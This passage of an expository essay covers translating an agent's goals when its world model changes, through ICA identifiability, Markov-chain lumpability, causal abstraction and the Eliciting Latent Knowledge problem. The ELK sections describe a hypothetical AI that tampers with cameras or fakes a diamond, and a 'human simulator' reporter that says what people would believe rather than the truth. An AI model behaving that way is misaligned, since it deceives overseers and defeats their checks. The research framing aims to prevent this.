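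Independent component analysis (ICA) applies this idea to data that are linear mixtures of independent sources. Its central theorem, which *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) credits to Comon (1994), is that the data determine the sources up to order, scale and a constant shift if at most one source is Gaussian. If every source has mean 0 and variance 1, only order and sign remain undetermined.

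For n standardised sources, "raise z₁" has 2n possible translations, one for raising and one for lowering each source. Two sources give four translations, as with the lamps. The agent can often narrow these down further by comparing the shapes of the distributions. If the old model records that z₁ has a long right tail and z₂ is symmetric, the agent can identify both z₁ and its sign in the new model.

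Scale matters when a goal trades variables off against each other. Measuring z₁ in different units could turn "raise z₁ + z₂" into "raise 2z₁ + z₂". Setting every variance to 1 removes this freedom by convention, but it makes one standard deviation of each source equally valuable under "raise z₁ + z₂", which the programmer may not have intended.

If the mixing can be nonlinear, independence no longer rules out rotations, even for non-Gaussian sources. One can stretch each of two independent variables separately until it is Gaussian, rotate the pair, and then reverse the stretching. The results are independent and have the original distributions, but each depends on both original variables. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) credits Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) with showing that independence and deterministic mixing give no meaningful guarantee. It cites Locatello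 and colleagues (2019) on how methods that learn representations without labels often lack guarantees. Since then, researchers have looked for additional assumptions that would restore uniqueness.

### What newer theorems assume and leave open

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) proves such a theorem for LeJEPA, a method that trains a network to give similar representations to related observations, such as two successive frames of a video. The training also pushes the representations towards a standard normal distribution, since otherwise the network could give every image the same representation.

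The theorem assumes that the world has n independent, standard normal variables, which change from one observation to the next by

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh standard normal noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. Let h(z) be the representation that the network ends up giving to a world in state z. If h(z) is also standard normal, the average squared distance between successive representations is at least 2(1 − ρ)n, and it reaches this minimum exactly when h(z) = Qz for some rotation or reflection Q.

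The proof splits each component of h into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-degree parts. The part of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ between one observation and the next. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 for a linear part, 0.81 for a quadratic part and 0.73 for a cubic part, so any nonlinear distortion makes successive representations less similar. This rules out nonlinear scrambling but does not constrain Q at all. Klindt and colleagues also show that, in a broader class of worlds with independent variables and additive noise, LeJEPA's guarantee holds only if the variables are Gaussian. ICA, by contrast, can exclude rotations, but it needs non-Gaussian sources to do so.

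Klindt and colleagues argue that recovery up to Q is good enough for planning, and prove that plans made with the learned variables are optimal in the true ones. The proof requires costs that stay the same under every rotation of the state. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) calls this a strong hypothesis. It is very restrictive for translating goals, because such a cost can depend on the state only through its distance from the origin, so it cannot express a goal like "move the cup and leave the knife alone".

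The planning experiments set a goal by giving the system a target image, then measure the distance between the current representation and the target's. The network applies the same rotation to both, so the distance doesn't change. Goals specified by example can therefore avoid an ambiguity that affects goals written in terms of a coordinate.

The Gaussian assumption also matters in practice. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* reports tests on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the researchers drew the joint angles from a normal distribution, a linear fit explained up to 95% of the variance between true and learned variables. When they used recordings of the arm under a trained controller, the fit never explained more than 50% overall. This is a problem for agents with goals, because their own behaviour produces data like the controller recordings. The researchers recommend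 exploration that resembles a random walk, and concede that observations alone can never show whether the world's variables are Gaussian.

Zheng, Klindt and colleagues try to determine Q with DSReg, a procedure that can be run on a network after LeJEPA training. DSReg looks for the rotation that gives the fewest dependencies between latent variables and observed quantities. Suppose the cup's position affects two observed quantities and the knife's position affects three others, which makes five dependencies. If a rotation mixes the two variables, each mixture affects all five quantities, which makes ten. In practice, DSReg minimises a smoother measure of the dependencies' total size. Zheng and colleagues call the set of quantities that a variable affects its footprint. They prove that minimising the exact count recovers every variable up to order and sign if no two footprints are identical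 and the effects of different variables do not cancel. Footprints may overlap, or one may contain another, as when the lighting affects everything in the scene.

On simulated and rendered scenes, DSReg did about as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. When two variables had identical footprints, it found the pair but could not separate them, as the theory predicts. Nobody has yet tested it on a physical robot. The mixed variables still predict every image as well as the separate ones, so only the assumption about the world favours the separate ones. Someone could maintain that the mixtures were the real variables without contradicting any observation. They would only have to accept that the mixtures' effects on some observed quantities happen to cancel.

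Other theorems leave different kinds of freedom. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes that the variables affect the observations in locally perpendicular directions, which leaves a single constant rotation undetermined. If at most one variable is Gaussian, that freedom disappears, but the order of the variables and an arbitrary stretching of each one remain undetermined. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) compares at least two additional environments and leaves a similar stretching undetermined.

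Stretching a latent variable can change an agent's decisions even when it preserves "more is better". Suppose an agent can either have z₁ = 1 for certain or toss a fair coin for z₁ = 0 or 1.5. If its utility is z₁, the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.75, so the agent takes the certain option, which has a utility of 1. If the goal is translated as z₁³, the certain option still has a utility of 1, but the expected utility of the coin toss rises to about 1.69, so the agent chooses the toss.

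*Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) uses data from several domains, such as different hospitals, to recover variables that may depend on one another. It recovers them up to order, scale and a sign that may differ between domains, so an agent could raise a quantity in one hospital and lower it in another. This problem does not arise if the scaling factors that relate the domains are known to share a sign.

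With weaker assumptions, some mixing remains. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026), each recovered variable can depend on the true one and on certain of its neighbours in the causal graph. The agent would then know which other variables might have been mixed into its goal, but not how much of each. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, recover concepts by comparing classes of observations that differ enough in which concepts they contain. Where the classes differ too little, their method is still guaranteed to recover as many concepts as local comparisons allow, so some parts of a goal may have a definite translation while others do not.

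## Several coarse-grainings of the same detailed model

A new world model often describes the same things as the old one in finer detail, so many new states correspond to each old state. A map that sends every new state to exactly one old state is called a *coarse-graining*. Two different coarse-grainings of the new model may reproduce the old model exactly, even if the old model has no symmetry.

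### When a grouping is exact

Suppose an agent's old model contains a pump that is either idle or running. At each tick, an idle pump starts with probability 0.2 and a running pump stops with probability 0.5. The agent wants the pump to run, so U is 1 for running and 0 for idle. This model has no non-trivial automorphism, because swapping its two states would also swap the probabilities 0.2 and 0.5.

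Then the agent learns that there are two pumps, A and B, which work independently and with the same probabilities as the old pump. The new model has four states. In state 10, for example, A is running and B is idle. Each column of the table lists the probabilities of the next state.

| | from 00 | from 01 | from 10 | from 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to 00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| to 01 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
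| to 10 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| to 11 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave the condition for an exact grouping, and *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) restates it. For any two groups G and H, every state in G must have the same total probability of moving into H. A model that meets this condition is *strongly lumpable*, and the shared totals are the transition probabilities of the rougher model.

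Grouping by pump A puts 00 and 01 in the idle group and 10 and 11 in the running group. The probability of moving from 00 to the running group is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2, and from 01 it is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.2. The probability of staying in the running group is 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.5 from 10, and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from 11. These are the same as the old pump's probabilities.

Grouping the states by whether the pumps agree fails the test, because the probability that they disagree at the next tick is 0.32 from 00 but 0.5 from 11. Someone who knew only that the pumps agreed could not give a single probability, and could predict better by remembering what happened earlier.

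*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) gives the general theorem that the grouped process needs no memory of earlier groups, whatever the starting distribution, if and only if the grouping is strongly lumpable. *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* defines a weaker property, weak lumpability, which requires only that the grouping work for some starting distribution. This is not enough for an agent, because its actions may change the distribution. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup, 2007) expresses the strong condition as a matrix equation. With starting states in columns, this is the transition equation T_old φ = φ T_new, so an exact grouping is a definite map that satisfies it.

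### Which pump was it?

Grouping the states by pump B works just as well. B starts with probability 0.2 from both 00 and 10, and keeps running with probability 0.5 from both 01 and 11. So "keep the pump running" may translate as "keep A running" or as "keep B running". Of the fifteen ways to group four states, five are exact: by A, by B, by the number of running pumps, with every state separate, and with all states together. Only the groupings by A and by B leave two states, as the old model requires.

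The rival translations arise here because the new model contains two copies of the old one, whereas in the lamp example they came from symmetries of the old model. Exchanging the pumps is a symmetry of the new model, but the ambiguity doesn't depend on it. If pump B also rang a bell, exchanging the pumps would no longer be a symmetry, but each pump would still run as before, so both groupings would remain exact.

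Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup point out that a model can have several exact groupings, which need not be refinements of one another. They list ten for a model with eight states. In a world where nothing changes, every grouping is exact, so a model with ten states has 115,975 of them.

Their theorem also leads to a test for this kind of ambiguity. Give a pump a score of 2 when it is idle and −5 when it is running. Its expected score one tick later is 0.3 times its present score, whichever state it is in. Such a score is an eigenvector, and 0.3 is its eigenvalue. Any exact grouping turns an eigenvector of the old model into an eigenvector of the new one with the same eigenvalue. If all the new model's eigenvalues differ, each has only one eigenvector, apart from scale. Two exact groupings that use every old state must then produce the same groups, and can differ only by an automorphism of the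 old model. With two pumps, this condition fails because the eigenvalue 0.3 occurs twice, once for A's score and once for B's.

A sensor can rule out one of the groupings. Suppose the old model includes a gauge that reads "high" 90% of the time when the pump is running and 20% when it is idle. If the gauge is attached to pump A, it reads "high" 90% of the time in state 10. The grouping by B treats state 10 as an idle pump and predicts 20%, so it violates the sensor equation. Even a poor gauge would exclude the grouping by B, as long as its readings depended on whether A was running. An action that started only A would also exclude it. A gauge that the agent acquires after changing models doesn't help, because the old model makes no predictions about it.

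In a 2013 response to de Blanc, Thomas Colthurst suggested that agents would seldom need to construct φ, because evidence strong enough to make an agent change its model would usually also show how the old and new models are related. Special relativity, for instance, came with a rule for composing velocities. Colthurst's suggestion seems right if the agent discovered pump B by following a pipe from pump A, since it would know which pump it had been dealing with. The evidence is less likely to help if the agent learned about both pumps from a plan of the site.

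### Values within a group

Colthurst's main objection was to the translated utility U∘φ, which he thought could be wrong even when φ was right. In his example, the world is a line with positions from 0 to 9, and U(x) = x. The agent then finds that the positions run from 0 to 99. The obvious grouping drops the last digit, so U∘φ is a step function, equal to 0 at positions 0 to 9, 1 at positions 10 to 19, and so on. Colthurst thought the agent would want a utility that increases smoothly, such as y/10 for a new position y.

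These utilities can lead to different decisions. Suppose the agent can have position 59 for certain, or toss a fair coin to get either 50 or 60. On the staircase, 59 is worth 5 and the toss is worth 5.5 on average, so the agent tosses the coin. On the slope, 59 is worth 5.9 and the toss is still worth 5.5, so the agent takes 59.

One reply to Colthurst was that de Blanc's maps are probabilistic, so the translated utility need not jump. For example, φ could send new position 37 to old position 3 with probability 0.3 and to old position 4 with probability 0.7, giving it a utility of 3.7. Whether the agent may use such a map depends on its actions and sensors. Suppose it can only wait or move right by one old position (ten new ones), and it stops at the right-hand end of the line. The transition equation then holds both for the grouping and for a map that blends neighbouring positions in this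 way and sends every new position from 90 upwards to old position 9.

A sensor that always reports the agent's position in the old model can determine which map is allowed. If it reports 3 everywhere from 30 to 39, only the grouping satisfies the sensor equation. If it reports 3 with probability 0.3 and 4 with probability 0.7 at position 37, and blends its readings similarly elsewhere, only the blended map satisfies it. The reply is therefore correct about what φ can do, but an agent cannot adopt a blended map just to make its utility smooth. Colthurst's objection still applies when the sensor reports only the first digit.

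His own proposal was to put a prior over all utility functions on the new model. The agent would then choose the most probable one whose average over each group equals the group's old utility. The averages supply only ten equations for a hundred unknown values, so the prior does most of the work. (The slope y/10 narrowly fails, since its average from 30 to 39 is 3.45. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes this without affecting any decision.)

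Colthurst suggested the prior should favor smooth functions, which give similar values to states that the agent's actions connect. It should also favor functions that respect the model's symmetries and functions that short, fast programs can compute. He called such considerations "meta-preferences" and thought mathematics could only partly supply them. If an agent is risk-averse about one resource and then discovers another, its old utility function doesn't determine how much risk to take with the new one. The designer has to provide an answer, or at least a way of finding one.

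Suppose the new utility function must treat the two pumps alike, and its averages must match the old values whether we group by A or by B. All of the following functions meet both requirements, but "keep A running" and "keep B running" do not.

| New goal | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pumps running | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| At least one pump running | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| As many pumps running as possible | −½ | ½ | ½ | 1½ |

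The agent now has to decide whether a second running pump is essential, worthless or just as good as the first, rather than choose between A and B. The old goal contains nothing about second pumps.

### Diamonds made of carbon-13

The diamond maximiser, whose programmers didn't know about nuclei, faces the same problem. Nuclear physics divides carbon into isotopes, which all have six protons but different numbers of neutrons. Arbital discusses whether carbon-14 would count as carbon. Carbon-13 is a more practical example, since it is stable and makes up about 1.1% of natural carbon.

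Both carbon-12 and carbon-13 form the bonds that the programmers had in mind, so grouping atoms by their number of protons preserves the old chemistry almost perfectly. (The masses differ. If the old model gave all carbon atoms the same weight, a crystal of pure carbon-13 would be about 8% heavier than it predicted.) But the programmers' definition gave a value to carbon, and they had only ever dealt with the natural mixture. If an average atom in a diamond is worth 1, the values of the two isotopes must satisfy

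0.989 u₁₂ + 0.011 u₁₃ = 1.

Carbon-12 and carbon-13 could both be worth 1. Alternatively, carbon-12 could be worth 1.011 and carbon-13 nothing, or carbon-13 could be worth 91 and carbon-12 nothing. As long as the agent works with the natural mixture, it would take the same actions under all three goals. Once it can separate isotopes, the second goal gives it a reason to remove the carbon-13 from its diamonds, and the third gives it a reason to remove the carbon-12, which makes up nearly all of them.

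Colthurst's rule would give the isotopes equal weight in the average, even if one of them was rare. Weighting them by their natural abundance seems more faithful to what the programmers had experienced. But the equation would still have two unknowns.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, if something valuable turns out to consist of something else, its value should carry over to what it consists of. Both isotopes would then count equally, as they do under U∘φ. This default is sensible, since few people would expect a jeweller to care about neutrons, but it can be overridden. The article gives the example of someone who values warmth and has never distinguished the heat of chili peppers from the heat of a fireplace. After learning that these are physically different, that person might still value both, or might have reason to reconsider.

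Arbital compares the isotopes to chimpanzees. Suppose someone whose values refer to persons learns that minds have parts. A chimpanzee has some parts of a human mind but lacks others, such as recursive language. Any new definition of "person" in terms of these parts will implicitly determine how much chimpanzees matter. The choice of definition may depend on many of that person's other values, and better predictions of chimpanzee behavior would not settle it.

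### Agreement under interventions

A realistic diamond maximiser would use several levels of description at once. In Arbital's example of an airplane, an agent would think about wings when doing aerodynamics and atoms when doing chemistry. According to the article, nobody had yet proposed a formalism for probabilistic reasoning with such multi-level maps. Research on *causal abstraction* provides part of one by defining when a rough causal model agrees with a detailed one.

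A causal model calculates each variable from other variables and from random background factors. An *intervention* sets a variable by hand and disconnects it from its usual causes. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, use a map τ from detailed states to rough ones, and a map ω from detailed interventions to rough ones. The rough model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

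τ(P_detailed^do(i)) = P_rough^do(ω(i)).

On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and then translate the resulting distribution, while on the right, we translate the intervention and then carry it out in the rough model. Every rough intervention must also be the translation under ω of some detailed intervention, and if one intervention extends another, their translations must be related in the same way. The transition equation already requires agreement about the agent's own actions, but a causal model also covers interventions that the agent may be unable to perform.

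Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate a bad grouping with cholesterol. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments gave conflicting results. On the current view, one type of cholesterol, LDL, is harmful and another, HDL, is protective. Two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart. The grouping fails because the coarse model can't give "raise total cholesterol" a single effect that is correct for both diets. An agent told to lower total cholesterol to protect patients' hearts would need a new goal.

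Interventions can also help an agent distinguish a thing from a sign of it. Suppose pump A fills a tank, and a light on a control panel is on exactly when the pump is running. If nobody touches the light, grouping states by the pump or by the light gives the same result. But holding the light on by hand doesn't make the tank fill any faster. So if the old model includes the tank and the pump's effect on it, the agent has grounds for rejecting the grouping by the light.

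But Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformations can hide important differences, partly because ω, which translates interventions, is chosen separately from τ, which translates states. Suppose pump A is certain to be idle unless someone starts it. One could then translate "hold the light on" as "hold the pump running and the water level low". The rough model would predict the result of this intervention correctly, and the grouping by the light might still count as an exact transformation. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. Holding the light on leaves the water level free, so the translation must also leave it free and becomes "hold the pump running". The rough model then predicts the wrong water level.

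Two models can also agree only because of a particular probability distribution. For example, a lamp might light if its switch is up and a fair coin lands tails, or if the switch is down and the coin lands heads. The lamp lights half the time whether the switch is up or down, so a model in which the switch has no effect passes the test. It would fail if the coin were biased. Beckers and Halpern exclude such cases by requiring the models to agree under every probability distribution over the background conditions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes an exact transformation in which a causal relation disappears, and notes that the test becomes weaker when it allows fewer interventions. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) also calls exact transformations "arguably too flexible".

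Researchers disagree somewhat about how far to take this. Beckers and Halpern's stricter definitions depend only on a model's equations. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) starts from probabilities, with no underlying equations. De Blanc's transition matrices also give only probabilities, so if the coin is not part of the state, an agent that has only those matrices cannot detect what the coin conceals.

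A *strong abstraction* must allow every intervention on the rough model's variables, and each must correspond to an intervention on the detailed model. This excludes most of the rotations that trouble latent-variable models. Suppose τ turns z₁ and z₂ into two mixtures by rotating them through 30 degrees. Fixing one mixture while leaving the other free would require z₁ and z₂ to vary together, which one cannot achieve by setting either of them, or both, to fixed values. So the rotated model is not a strong abstraction. This result takes the detailed model's variables for granted. If the new model had itself learned a mixture of the cup's position and the knife's, the same test would favor the mixture. (The choice of variables is also a difficulty for attempts to group the states of a quantum system into classical objects.)

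The strictest definition is *constructive abstraction*, which divides the detailed variables into separate clusters and calculates each coarse variable from one cluster. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents some strong abstractions that are not constructive. Even constructive abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the calculation within a cluster can be, which matters when the detailed model is a neural network.

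Even so, both pumps pass. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) allows one extra cluster for variables that the rough model ignores. The agent can put B there and keep A, or do the reverse. An intervention on the ignored pump then translates as doing nothing, which is correct because the intervention doesn't affect the other pump. Symmetries of the old model also pass. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that relabelling variables is an exact transformation, and so is any sequence of exact transformations. They regard the relabelling result as a sanity check, since variable names should not affect a model's predictions.

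These conditions don't determine values within a group either. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, a campaign can run one or both of two advertisements to influence 99 voters. The detailed model records each vote, while the rough one records the winner and the totals for three groups of 33. The models agree about the advertisements' effects, but fixing one person's vote doesn't fix a group's total, so that intervention has no counterpart in the rough model. An agent whose old goal was to raise the first group's total may later find that it can approach voters individually. The old goal gives it no reason to prefer one voter in that group to another, even if the programmer would have cared a great deal about who was persuaded.

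## Maps that keep the predictions and lose the goal

A *degenerate map* satisfies every prediction equation but erases almost all the distinctions the goal depended on. Mixing several good maps can produce one.

### Blending exact maps

Suppose φ and ψ both satisfy the prediction equations, and let λ be a number between 0 and 1. The blend λφ + (1 − λ)ψ translates each new state by φ with probability λ and by ψ otherwise. It satisfies the equations too:

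T_oldˣ(λφ + (1 − λ)ψ) = λφT_newˣ + (1 − λ)ψT_newˣ = (λφ + (1 − λ)ψ)T_newˣ

A_old(λφ + (1 − λ)ψ) = λA_new + (1 − λ)A_new = A_new.

The exact maps form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two exact maps is also exact. An agent that has two exact maps therefore has infinitely many. The translated utilities blend in the same proportions, so there is a continuum of goals between those produced by any two rival maps. With the two pumps, an equal blend of "keep A running" and "keep B running" gives the states 00, 01, 10 and 11 utilities of 0, ½, ½ and 1. The agent then wants as many pumps running as possible, a goal that neither original map produces.

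Demanding agreement about whole sequences of readings doesn't help, because if φ and ψ each give a sequence the right probability, any weighted average of them does too.

In the two-lamp example, where the goal was to have lamp 1 on, we can write down every exact map. Let p be the probability that the map sends 00 to itself rather than to 11, and q the probability that it sends 01 to itself rather than to 10. The sensor rules out all other destinations, and the toggle action then determines where 10 and 11 go. The translated utilities are as follows.

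| New state | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 1 − p | 1 − q | q | p |

The exact maps form a square, with the four rival goals at its corners. A rule that ignores labels would have to return the average of the four, which lies at the centre (p = q = ½) and leaves the agent indifferent.

Near the centre, the agent still has a goal. If p and q are both 0.51, the utilities are 0.49 with lamp 1 off and 0.51 with it on, and an agent that cares about nothing else will act exactly as it would with utilities of 0 and 1. If p and q are both 0.49, it will try to turn the lamp off, so a small numerical error can reverse the goal. If the agent also wants the room warm, and the blend doesn't change that part of its utility, the lamp will have only a fiftieth of the weight the programmer gave it.

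Indifference can also arise without blending. The old pump model had no sensor and no actions. A pump that starts with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.5 runs two sevenths of the time in the long run. One map sends every new state to the same distribution, five sevenths idle and two sevenths running. A step of the old model leaves this distribution unchanged, so the map is exact whatever the new model describes. Every new state then gets a utility of 2/7. A sensor would exclude this map if its readings had different probabilities in different new states.

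De Blanc's two-way criterion penalises both of these maps for the information they lose. One could also require φ to send each new state to a single old state. This would exclude the blends, but it would also exclude the split middle cell in the corridor, which was a reasonable approximation. It would still allow some degenerate maps.

### Translating through observations

Another way to translate is to ignore the internal structure of both models. The agent uses the new model to work out what its sensors would show, and then infers the old state from that. For a single reading o, the map is

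φ_obs(i, j) = Σₒ P_old(i | o) A_new(o, j),

where P_old(i | o) is the probability of old state i after reading o, calculated by Bayes' rule from the old model's prior. For a series of readings, o stands for the whole series.

If both models imply the same overall frequencies of readings, φ_obs preserves predictions on average, because it turns the new model's distribution over states into the old model's prior. Predictions for particular states can still get worse. Suppose that in the old model a vault is equally likely to contain a diamond or to be empty, and that a camera is correct 99% of the time. Take a new state in which the diamond is there and the camera works as before. The new model gives a probability of 0.99 that the camera will show a diamond. The translation gives a probability of 0.9802 that the diamond is there (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01), from which the old model predicts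 the same image with probability 0.9706. This is lower because the translated prediction includes the camera's errors three times (in producing the image, in inferring the old state from it, and in predicting the image again), while the new model's prediction includes them once. If the old model's camera made no errors, the sensor equation would hold exactly.

Predictions about change can also fail. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, and the photograph will fall down tomorrow. The new model predicts that tomorrow's image will show an empty pedestal, but the translated state very probably contains a real diamond, which should still be there tomorrow. Inferring the old state from both today's and tomorrow's readings would expose this theft, but not one in which the photograph never falls.

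To see what happens to the goal, substitute φ_obs into the translated utility:

(U∘φ_obs)(j) = Σₒ A_new(o, j) V(o), where V(o) = Σᵢ U(i) P_old(i | o).

V(o) is the expected utility for someone who knows only the reading. The new state j affects the result only through the readings it produces, so two states that look the same always get the same value. A goal about diamonds has become a goal about images of diamonds, the kind of percept-based goal de Blanc wanted to avoid. If a diamond is worth 1 and an empty vault 0, the real diamond in the example gets utility 0.9802. A photograph that always looks like a diamond gets 0.99, so the agent should prefer the photograph.

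Prediction matching can even favor this result. The old model had no state for a photograph. If the agent translates the thief's photograph as "no diamond", as the programmer would want, the old model gives the image a probability of 0.01, while the new model gives it 1. If the agent translates it as "diamond", the old model gives the image a probability of 0.99, which is much closer to the new model's prediction.

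With a richer old model, the equations no longer favor a wrong map over the intended one, but both can still fit equally well. Suppose the old model has three permanent states, a real diamond, a photograph and an empty pedestal, with prior probabilities of 0.9, 0.001 and 0.099, and a camera that never errs. The new model has the same three states. The intended map and φ_obs both satisfy every equation, but the intended map sends the photograph to the photograph, with a utility of 0, while φ_obs sends both the diamond and the photograph to the same mixture, which is about 99.9% diamond.

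### The direct translator and the human simulator

This is the central problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. The report imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A trained predictor takes camera footage and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose videos look best. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow to predict the video correctly, but the people watching see only a safe diamond.

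The proposed remedy is for the developers to add a *reporter*, a second output that can use the predictor's internal calculations, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and they hope that it will also answer correctly in harder cases.

Christiano and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that people and the predictor both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by conditional probabilities. People's network corresponds to the old model and the predictor's to the new one. The developers want a reporter called the *direct translator*, which calculates each human variable from the predictor's variables. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the direct translator can find the diamond and report the human category for its location, such as "inside the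 vault" or "in a robber's pack".

The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them. *Prizes for ELK proposals* defines it as a map that translates the observations correctly and then uses inference in the human model to fill in everything else. The human simulator is φ_obs with a video instead of a single reading.

In the training cases, people's conclusions are correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. If the AI finds a plan that involves tampering nobody could detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the training data contained human mistakes, training would favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

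Besides penalties for complexity and computing time, Christiano and colleagues consider several other ways to favor the direct translator. One uses the translator's close dependence on its predictor. The translator might detect a diamond by comparing the predictor's 38th and 187th variables, which would produce nonsense with any other predictor. A human simulator needs only the video, so it would work with many predictors, and training could penalize reporters that do. But a human simulator could avoid this penalty by containing a description of the right predictor and answering nonsensically when attached to any other. This would add little complexity if the predictor was simple to describe, as a model of basic physics might be.

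Another idea is to reward reporters that use the predictor's early calculations, since the predictor has to work out where the diamond is before it can work out the video. The counterexample is a robber who first makes the camera show a safe diamond forever, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera has been tampered with, the predictor has worked out what people will believe but not whether the theft will happen. A reporter that answers as soon as it can establish either one will finish early and report that the diamond is safe.

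The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals to recognise a human simulator by its resemblance to a known model of human behavior, for example by testing how well its internal activity predicts what a person will do. But a direct translator's activity would also help predict this, because in easy cases the truth predicts what people believe very well.

### Which reporter does training produce?

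In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) replace the human judge with an evaluator, which can be any mechanism that scores answers by its own best guess. They call a system that reproduces those guesses an evaluation simulator. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that stays optimal under all changes of circumstances is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable systems may still produce an evaluation simulator.

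The second theorem shows only that this can happen, not how likely it is. It follows fairly directly from the fact that honest answers and simulated evaluations earn the same score in training. The indifference condition also leaves room for methods that examine a system's internal workings. The result is striking because the problem remains even when the developers and the AI use the same variables and every question refers clearly to one of them, as Friedl and colleagues assume.

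Experiments give some grounds for hope. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) looked for patterns in a model's internal activity that point to the truth even when its output is false. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that simple linear classifiers in this line of work could recover correct answers from a model's activity when the model answered wrongly, so the information can be present and accessible. But the researchers knew the correct answers, and a classifier that succeeds on questions people can check might be detecting either the truth or what a careful person would conclude.

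Other work tries to build the distinction into the system. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it in deployment to answer for an ideal evaluator. This might produce honest answers, but the model could also extrapolate to an evaluator who is merely harder to fool. The design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) expresses hidden variables as statements in ordinary language, with one syntax for facts and another for what somebody would say. A user can then ask whether the diamond is there without asking what a person would report. The paper concedes that this captures only beliefs the system can put into words and does not fully solve the problem. None of these works settles which reporter ordinary training would produce in a system whose concepts differ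 from ours.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

A translation map can also do so much of the calculation itself that the new model hardly matters. Suppose both lamps are initially off, and the new model includes a log that counts how often the agent has toggled them. Someone has since removed the lamps and left the sensor stuck on "the lamps agree". Let φ send states with an even count to 00 and states with an odd count to 11. This φ sends each new state to exactly one old state and satisfies every prediction equation. But it translates the goal of having lamp 1 on into the goal of having an odd count in the log, because it runs the old model on the record of the agent's actions and uses no information about the lamps themselves.

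*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more general result of this sort about neural networks. Researchers who want to know how a network solves a task often propose a simple algorithm and test whether it is a causal abstraction of the network. They train an *alignment map*, an invertible function that re-encodes a layer's activity as a new list of variables, and assign some of these to each variable of the algorithm. Then they run the network on one input, replace the assigned variables with their values from another input, convert the result back into layer activity, and run the rest of the network. They make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The share of tests in which the outputs match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

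If the alignment map may be any invertible function, Sutter and colleagues prove that every algorithm passes this test on every network that meets five conditions:

- The number of possible inputs is finite or countably infinite.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
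- The network gets the task right.

Roughly, the activity in each layer identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and set the activity so that the network gives the same output. The tests use only values that arise from real inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

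In practice, they often could. In one experiment, a small network received four vectors and had to decide whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. With linear alignment maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer for the algorithms that compare the vectors in pairs, which seemed to show where the network kept the relevant information. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80%. However, accuracy for an algorithm that copied the first vector stayed near 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the nonlinear maps were still too small.

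The researchers also tested Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on completing sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm checks the order of the names and chooses the recipient. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, while an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

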